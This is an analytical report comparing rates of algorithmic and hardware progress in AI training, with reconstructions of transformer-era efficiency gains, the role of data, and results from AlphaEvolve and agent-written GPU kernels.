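Comparing models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training method. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The best models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Matching that improvement with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

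This result relies on only 12 LLaMA models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute seemed to help the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the estimate based on them attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them.

The highest estimates are of a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed for a level of capability falls after a model first reaches that level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took each level on a widely used index, found each model that had reached it with less compute than any before, and drew a line through those models. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data fell 57-fold.

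The individual lines are very noisy, with slopes from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. On the steepest line, xAI's Grok 3 came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less estimated compute. Nobody had invented a far better algorithm in that week, so Grok 3 had probably used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and one large LLaMA model. The objection was mostly wrong, because without those two models the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. Taking other evidence into account, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives a best guess of 20-fold.

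Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, so a company that wants to build the world's most capable model on its existing chips cannot count on similar savings. The catch-up rate is therefore likely too high an estimate of how fast such a company could improve its software.

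*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on how progress is defined. Progress that all developers shared cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the least compute that any major developer used to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. These larger factors include methods particular to one company and peculiarities of single models, as well as general progress.

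A newsletter post by Epoch AI reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year across all stages of training. As a simple check, it also compares two OpenAI models. With about the same training compute, gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate a year | Range |
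|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and co-workers (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress all developers shared, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | none stated |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, best guess | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are judgements. The range for the 2024 study is also wider than the one first published, because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. A reasonable estimate for progress at the frontier seems to be 3 to 10-fold a year, though the rate could be considerably lower. One reason is that several methods assume all companies have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this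 assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of one published estimate.

Evidence from the prices companies charge for running models also favours the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites a study of these prices by Hans Gundlach and co-workers. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency had risen about threefold a year. That estimate is for using models, and training could improve at a different rate.

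A high rate also doesn't prove that people are inventing algorithms quickly. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs do not look different enough for that. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, and some may come from a few older inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew. Developers may also have trained models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure progress.

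### Choosing the right measure of hardware

Whether algorithms or chips have progressed faster depends on what counts as progress in chips, which could mean that a chip does more for its price or that companies buy more chips.

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3–1.5× |
| Spending on computing hardware | about 2.5× |
| Total supply of AI chips | about 3.3× |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4–5× |
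| Algorithmic efficiency of language models at the frontier | roughly 3–10× |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the lower figure for compute per dollar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the higher figure and the growth in spending. It also puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at fivefold.

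Algorithms have clearly improved faster than compute per dollar. Even a twofold yearly gain in algorithms, the low end of Epoch AI's guess, exceeds the 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar. This is the fair comparison between inventing better software and inventing better chips.

Chips also depend on human invention, and slow human research affects them as well as software. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding by Nicholas Bloom and co-workers that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

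The total supply of chips has grown much faster than their quality, mainly because companies are spending much more on them. Supply has grown 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the lower estimates for algorithmic progress and much more slowly than the higher ones. The data are too uncertain to show that people invent algorithms more slowly than factories make chips, or to show the opposite with confidence.

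Compute looks even more important in the data of Mertens and colleagues. The best-scoring model at the end of their study period used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best-scoring model at the start, while shared algorithmic progress was 7.5-fold. They concluded that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. But the 5,000-fold increase is based on just two models, one from Meta and one from OpenAI. If compute in the largest training runs grew 4 to 5-fold a year, it would have grown only about 10 to 15-fold over the same period. The comparison therefore overstates how far chips outpaced algorithms across the industry.

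Growth in chip supply also depends on spending continuing to rise. If AI companies' hardware budgets stopped rising, the compute they buy each year would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Algorithms could then easily become the faster-growing input, if researchers kept finding them at the same rate without the extra chips.

### New chips that wait for software

Chips sometimes arrive before software that uses them well. The version of FlashAttention written for the H100 appeared in July 2024, more than two years after NVIDIA announced the chip. The version for the B200 came out in 2026, about two years after NVIDIA announced that chip. Customers waited less time than that, because they receive chips months after the announcement and NVIDIA supplies its own software.

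Without any changes, the older FlashAttention-2 software ran almost 1.5 times as fast on the newer H100 chip as on the A100. Code properly fitted to the H100 then roughly doubled the speed again.

A factor of two matters to a company that spends billions on chips, but it is small compared with the growth rates for algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles in about eight months, so the worst of these delays set attention programs back by less than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, and whole models by even less.

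### Whether hardware waits for software or software for hardware

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if the software for human-level AI proved much harder to produce than the hardware. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful in the meantime. When somebody wrote the software, there would be enough computing power to run it very fast or in many copies. A long delay in software would therefore make the eventual change more sudden.

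Their scenario does not describe the AI industry very well. Companies have bought most of their AI chips to train and run existing software, which they adapt as they go. Large numbers of chips are not sitting idle for lack of software.

Still, they were right that a stock of chips makes a software advance more abrupt. If a company found a way to run its models with a tenth of the compute, it could run ten times as many copies on its existing chips as soon as it had installed the new programs. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the supply of chips would take almost two years to grow tenfold. This requires only that many chips are in place when the improvement arrives, whether or not software was the slower input beforehand.

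The economist Robin Hanson has argued that gains in software tend to follow gains in hardware. Faster and cheaper computers let people test methods they could not test before, and use methods that would have been too slow on older machines. That would explain why Grace found such similar rates for hardware and software. But growing investment in computing could explain it equally well, since it pays for both chip designers and programmers.

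Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 network somewhat supports Hanson. A small version of a modern image-recognition transformer performed poorly when Karpathy limited it to the original network's compute. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer designs may succeed partly because they rely on large matrix multiplications, which current chips do well. An inventor who had thought of the transformer in 1989 might have tested it, seen bad results and given up.

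But other techniques cut the same network's error by more than half using only the compute available in 1989, so some good ideas don't require better hardware. Programs in the logic contests also improved from one contest to the next on fixed hardware, though slowly. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities rose during a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. Hanson seems to be right about some algorithms, especially those whose benefits appear only in large models, but wrong about algorithms in general.

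## How gains from algorithms and gains from hardware combine

The two kinds of gain are usually multiplied, so 4 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency make 12 times the effective compute. On a graph of capability against training compute, the better method moves the whole line to the left by a factor of three, so small and large models save the same fraction of compute.

Ho and colleagues assumed this when they estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. They modelled capability as a straight line:

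capability = k × log(compute) + b

In their model, a new algorithm raises b, which adds the same capability at every scale. They acknowledge that a new algorithm might instead raise k, the slope. Developers with more compute would then gain more from it, so no single factor would describe the saving.

Multiplying hardware and software gains can also count one gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer exchanging data. Its engineers then rewrite the code and bring utilisation back to 60 per cent. The company now has twice its original useful compute, but multiplying a factor of 2 for the chips by 1.5 for the new code gives 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example and suggests that this kind of double counting inflated a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms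 were improving about fourfold a year. That is speculation, since Amodei did not explain how he reached his figure.

### How chips influence algorithms

Chips also affect which algorithms researchers find and use. Brundage (2015) describes several links in *Modeling Progress in AI*. Faster chips let researchers train larger networks on more data, so an existing algorithm can solve harder problems. They also let researchers test more ideas, as Hanson has argued. Software can also make more hardware usable, as when a program called DistBelief spread the training of one neural network over a large cluster of computers.

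Some methods help little until models reach a certain size. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. Such training rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never gets one has little to learn from. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones.

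The available chips also affect which research ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named after cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary parts by 1989, including backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network, but most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which are poor at multiplying large matrices. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on GPUs instead. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

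Specialised chips can put new ideas at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, because they rely on operations other than large matrix multiplications. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, takes two to three years, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to design for algorithms that are not already popular.

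The transformer suited GPUs unusually well because most of its work is matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit attracted tools, larger experiments and investment, which improved the transformer further. NVIDIA's newer chips suit it even better. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA reports that its Rubin chip does twice as much matrix multiplication per clock cycle as Blackwell and computes exponentials, a bottleneck on Blackwell, two to four times as fast. An algorithm that rarely uses either operation would gain much less from the new chip.

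The hardware lottery is hard to test, as Hooker grants, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Comparing algorithms by the number of operations they need, rather than by hours or dollars, removes some of the bias toward algorithms that suit existing chips. Those algorithms still benefit from the many years researchers have spent refining them.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress from its parts

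The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and co-workers implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model, or replace it with an older one, and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They compared versions of a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

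| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, instead of a simpler one | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (a simple function inside each layer) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05× |

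These gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with the older version of four components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For all the changes together, including the switch to transformers from the design that came before them, multiplication predicted 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. (Individual training runs, instead of curves fitted to many runs, would give 2.7 and 5.9, which are still well below the predictions.)

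Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part works worse in a modern model than it did alongside the parts of its own time. Swapping one modern part for an old one would therefore exaggerate the modern part's contribution. Multiplying gains from separate papers, each measured against a different model, risks the same mistake.

Even with rough estimates for improvements they did not test, the total at this small scale was about 76, nowhere near 22,000.

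### Transformers and LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with compute. Before the transformer, the leading design for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text.

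Some of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues put this part at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the modern transformer's avoidable loss and 14 per cent of the LSTM's. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer components barely changed the exponent.

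The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the avoidable loss down to 3.4. This is the same measurement as the 7.9 above, since 5.3 minus 1.9 is 3.4. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. If the curves are extended to the size of training runs in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

A second change, in how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-workers recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. By their formula, ten times the compute calls for 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and co-workers, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Over most of the range that developers now use,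 the Kaplan rule wastes more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, not experiments, to calculate the gain from switching rules. They assumed that developers followed the Kaplan rule until 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

Here is their reconstruction for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
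|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes together give a factor of about 1,300. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which is equivalent to counting doublings. The two changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 total doublings, or 88 per cent. The total gain is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000.

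Small developers gained far less. At 10^16 operations, the reconstructed gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

A hypothetical example shows how a steeper slope produces this pattern. Suppose researchers replace an old method with a new one and then invent nothing else. Halving the avoidable loss takes 16 times the compute with the old method (α = 1/4 in the formula above) and 8 times with the new one (α = 1/3). Both methods have the same loss at one unit of compute. Compute grows fourfold a year, or eightfold every 18 months.

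| Months since the switch | Compute used | Avoidable loss | Compute the old method would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 18 | 8 | 1/2 | 16 | 2× |
| 36 | 64 | 1/4 | 256 | 4× |
| 54 | 512 | 1/8 | 4,096 | 8× |

The company's algorithm never changed after the first day, but a researcher who compares each new model with the old method will find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 18 months, or grows 59 per cent a year. Between months 18 and 36 the company's compute grew eightfold, while its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match the new models, grew 16-fold. The usual accounting attributes the extra factor of two to new algorithms, although it came from using an existing algorithm on more chips.

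A researcher who takes the new method as the baseline will find no progress. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own curves. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the model for each token, with increasing compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

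A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without its baseline. The steady rates that earlier studies measured could have come from a few large inventions combined with a steady supply of chips.

### How well the finding holds up

The experiments were small. The largest transformer had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 and read only 128 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute of 2023. Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 operations to reach that threshold by their fitted curve, and their largest LSTM run probably used about 10^17.

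Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so their large share is better established than the 3,360-fold total.

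Other estimates of the transformer's gain are similar at moderate scales. Ho, Besiroglu and co-workers estimated 60-fold, and Sanderson and co-workers (2025) estimated 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 operations. The evidence on slopes is more mixed. A study of speech models found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do, but several other studies found that a model's design hardly changes the slope.

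The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Changing one setting, by turning off the dropout customarily used with LSTMs, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, tuned both designs and checked that a second layer did not help the LSTM, but they accept that better settings might still narrow the gap.

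A modern LSTM can do much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10^22 operations, so this comparison needs no long extrapolation. Across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, the xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer trained with the same amount. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length, which leaves more compute for a larger model.

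The xLSTM's developers ran this comparison themselves and used a fairly plain transformer based on Llama 2, so an independent test might show a smaller lead. Their result is consistent with the reconstruction, which needed an LSTM from before 2017 to explain what happened afterwards. But it suggests that the 352-fold gain came from replacing one particular kind of LSTM, and that designs which read text token by token could still be improved. The hardware lottery may help explain why researchers took so long to improve them.

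The reconstruction may also understate scale dependence because it treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but if either study is right, scale-dependent changes account for even more than 88 per cent.

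*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a different doubt. An earlier version of the reconstruction came within about threefold of the full 22,000 even though it left out methods for handling long texts, which should have contributed something. The current version leaves a larger gap that those methods could help explain.

### How much of the gain is better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Loss is also a poor measure of such gains, because it depends on which text the model has to predict. The researchers cite evidence that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but they left this difference out of their total because it was too uncertain.

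In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge grants that new designs and training procedures have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested directly whether progress comes mostly from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the recipes and datasets. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, not by their loss.

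With 10^19 operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, and the newest recipe gave a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained most of the differences in test scores. But the gains in compute efficiency seem to have overlapped. Using the newest data and recipe together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with 44-fold if the separate gains had multiplied.

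A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data the largest share. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better-fitted code and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they only illustrate how the gains could have combined.

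It is unclear whether data matters as much for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so it helps to give them only carefully selected text. Patel and Han suspect that large models can cope with worse text and may perform worse if strict filtering leaves too little text. Forethought cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. However, Patel and Han did not test text written by AI models or paid experts, which AI companies now rely on heavily.

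Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. As training runs grow, calculations become unstable and memory runs out, and much research on models has gone into preventing these failures. Such an improvement may save nothing on a small model, but without it a company could not use its additional chips, so dividing the credit between hardware and software makes little sense.

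### If chip growth slows

In the hypothetical example, if the company's compute stopped growing at month 36, the apparent gain would stay at 4 unless a new invention raised it. Slower growth in chips would therefore probably slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

Forethought estimated the size of this effect from an earlier version of the reconstruction, which ran to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, so a company that already uses transformers should expect even slower progress unless somebody finds a comparable invention.

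Such a slowdown in chips may come soon. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, as investment or factory capacity runs short. It expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after that.

New methods might also become harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method can look unremarkable, or even worse than the existing one, in a small test. Researchers who cannot run larger tests may discard it.

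But a company may still have a very large stock of chips when that stock stops growing. If the transformer had not been invented until now, a company with today's compute would get a gain of several hundredfold as soon as it trained a large model with it. Forethought adds that larger scales may make entirely new methods worthwhile, so past progress at 10^18 operations is a poor guide to what researchers could find with a billion times as many. Progress at fixed compute could therefore be faster than the historical record suggests, although nobody has evidence of how many such methods remain.

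Better data might also allow progress without more chips. Epoch AI suggests that companies could improve the practice tasks they use to train models to reason. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in data were the kind that AI systems could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. However, most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering the same pages again can help.

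## How AI systems search for faster programs, and how good the results are

A computer can often check without human help whether a new program is better. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both. AI systems can therefore look for faster programs by trial and error, and they have found many. Most of the gains come from fitting code to a chip, and a few from new algorithms. Reported speed-ups range from a few per cent to more than a thousandfold, largely because researchers start from very different programs.

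### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built several of the best-known systems. In 2022, AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaTensor was a specialised neural network. It learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. In 2023, AlphaDev also used reinforcement learning, to build short sorting routines from individual processor instructions.

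FunSearch, also from 2023, used fairly small language models trained only on code. It improved one short Python function at a time, usually 10 to 20 lines, and needed millions of attempts. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of attempts are enough. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models.

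### The search loop

An engineer first writes an evaluation function, a piece of code that gives every candidate program a score. For a kernel, the score might be its speed. The engineer also supplies a complete first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Instructions or research papers can go in as background. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some earlier programs that may offer useful ideas.
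2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as passages of old code paired with their replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores promising programs in the database, where they become starting points for later rounds.

Engineers often call the software that compiles, checks and times candidate programs a harness. It can save time by running small tests first and dropping any candidate that fails them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only correct programs with high scores return to the database.

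A search that always started from the best program so far could get stuck on small variations of one idea, so AlphaEvolve also keeps good programs that differ from the best one, partly by dividing its database into separate populations. In the 2025 experiments, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

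Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to test how much each one matters. The system did worse on both test problems when it kept returning to the first program instead of building on later ones. It also did worse on one of the problems when it used only a small language model. Repeated selection and the model's ability therefore both contribute to the results.

The loop needs a score that software can compute, so it cannot handle goals that require experiments by hand. It also works best when scoring takes little computing time. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to score one candidate, but a search with several thousand candidates would then take hundreds of thousands of hours. Timing a kernel usually takes far less, which helps explain why so much of this research is about kernels.

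AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a new algorithm. The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices of four rows and columns takes 64 multiplications of numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor got down to 47, but only in a special arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. (Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not extend to larger matrices.)

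This is a real discovery, but it saves only about 2 per cent of the multiplications. It is also unlikely to speed up AI models, which calculate with real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers generally takes at least three real-number multiplications, so the new method would need more of these than Strassen's.

### What AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini

AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution to AI training is a better way to choose the tile size for multiplying large matrices. The best size depends on the matrices' shapes and on many details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size in a kernel used to train the Gemini models. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule and timed each version on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The kernel's mathematics stayed the same, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results incorrect.

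The engineers collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, gave half the shapes to AlphaEvolve for the search, and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two figures, as does an interview with Novikov in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. All three accounts come from Google or its staff, so they are not independent confirmation.

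Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 per cent less time (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.187). If the kernel took up a share f of training time, the speedup shortened the whole run by a fraction 0.187 × f. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives f = 0.053, so the kernel probably accounted for about a twentieth of training time. (The 1 per cent is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent.) Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

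Google would need about 70 improvements of this size to double its training speed. It would need about 110 every year to match the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency commonly estimated for language models. Fitting code better to the chip could not sustain that pace, because the code would soon reach the chip's peak rate.

AlphaEvolve saved a larger share of the engineers' time. Tuning the kernel now takes days, down from months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to the announcement. That could matter a lot when engineers have to adapt their programs to a new chip.

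The other gains at Google were also modest overall. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in its data centres. On GPUs, AlphaEvolve made one FlashAttention kernel 32 per cent faster and the code around it 15 per cent faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, though other design software later found the same bits independently.

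A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google now regularly uses the system in designing TPUs, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code probably had much more room for improvement than Gemini's.

### Kernels that agents wrote

Other companies have set up similar loops with coding agents, which write, run and debug programs. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) made production kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours.

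A contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, allows a closer comparison. The organisers asked for fast kernels for NVIDIA's B200 and supplied baselines from FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's entries for five operators, the basic operations that kernels carry out. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote most of the code. Engineers designed the harness, collected good kernels for reference and suggested new directions when progress stalled. For comparison, Shui and colleagues gave the same operators to an agent that worked without such help.

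Luo and colleagues, at the company Intellifusion, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write kernels for three of the same operators. When an agent got stuck, the researchers redirected it, but they did not write, edit or review the kernel code. The agents read and wrote about 1.9 billion tokens.

In the table, 2× means the new kernel takes half as long as the one in the column heading. The figures for Luo and colleagues against FlashInfer are rough because they come from dividing one of the team's two published speed-ups over PyTorch by the other.

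| Operator | Shui, guided, vs FlashInfer | Shui, autonomous, vs FlashInfer | Luo vs FlashInfer | Luo vs PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which uses only selected tokens | 29.68× | 14.54× | about 18× | 181× |
| Selecting those tokens | 18.05× | 3.81× | about 21× | 1,101× |
| Gated delta network, reading a text | 13.70× | 1.03× | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 1.62× | 0.27× | about 2× | 93× |
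| Gated delta network, writing a text | 1.12× | 0.83× | – | – |

(A gated delta network is an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text.)

Results were better with expert guidance on every operator. Without it, the agent's kernels were slower than the baseline in two of the five cases. But the autonomous agent ran on different software, so guidance may not explain the whole difference. The teams also measured most of these figures themselves. In the contest's official evaluation, Intellifusion's mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as the baseline, a little below the team's own figure.

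FlashAttention is a harder target than most of these baselines because experts have refined it for years. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent that a person occasionally asked short questions, such as whether a measured gain might be noise. On the H200, the agent's kernel was on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. On Blackwell chips, another of its kernels was 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4.

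The second result depends partly on which jobs were tested. FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71 per cent of the B200's peak, and on jobs where it does, a kernel that does the same operations could be at most about 1.41 times as fast. Much of the 1.46-fold gain must therefore come from jobs on which FlashAttention-4 runs well below its best. On a set of shapes from production use, the gain was only 1.10-fold.

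Oliaro and colleagues had earlier built an autonomous agent for the H200 task, with profiling tools, technical documents and a memory of past lessons. After about 62 hours it reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3, while the agent that received questions reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same tests. A better autonomous agent might have done more. They cite another system, AVO, that beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5 per cent after trying more than 500 directions in a week.

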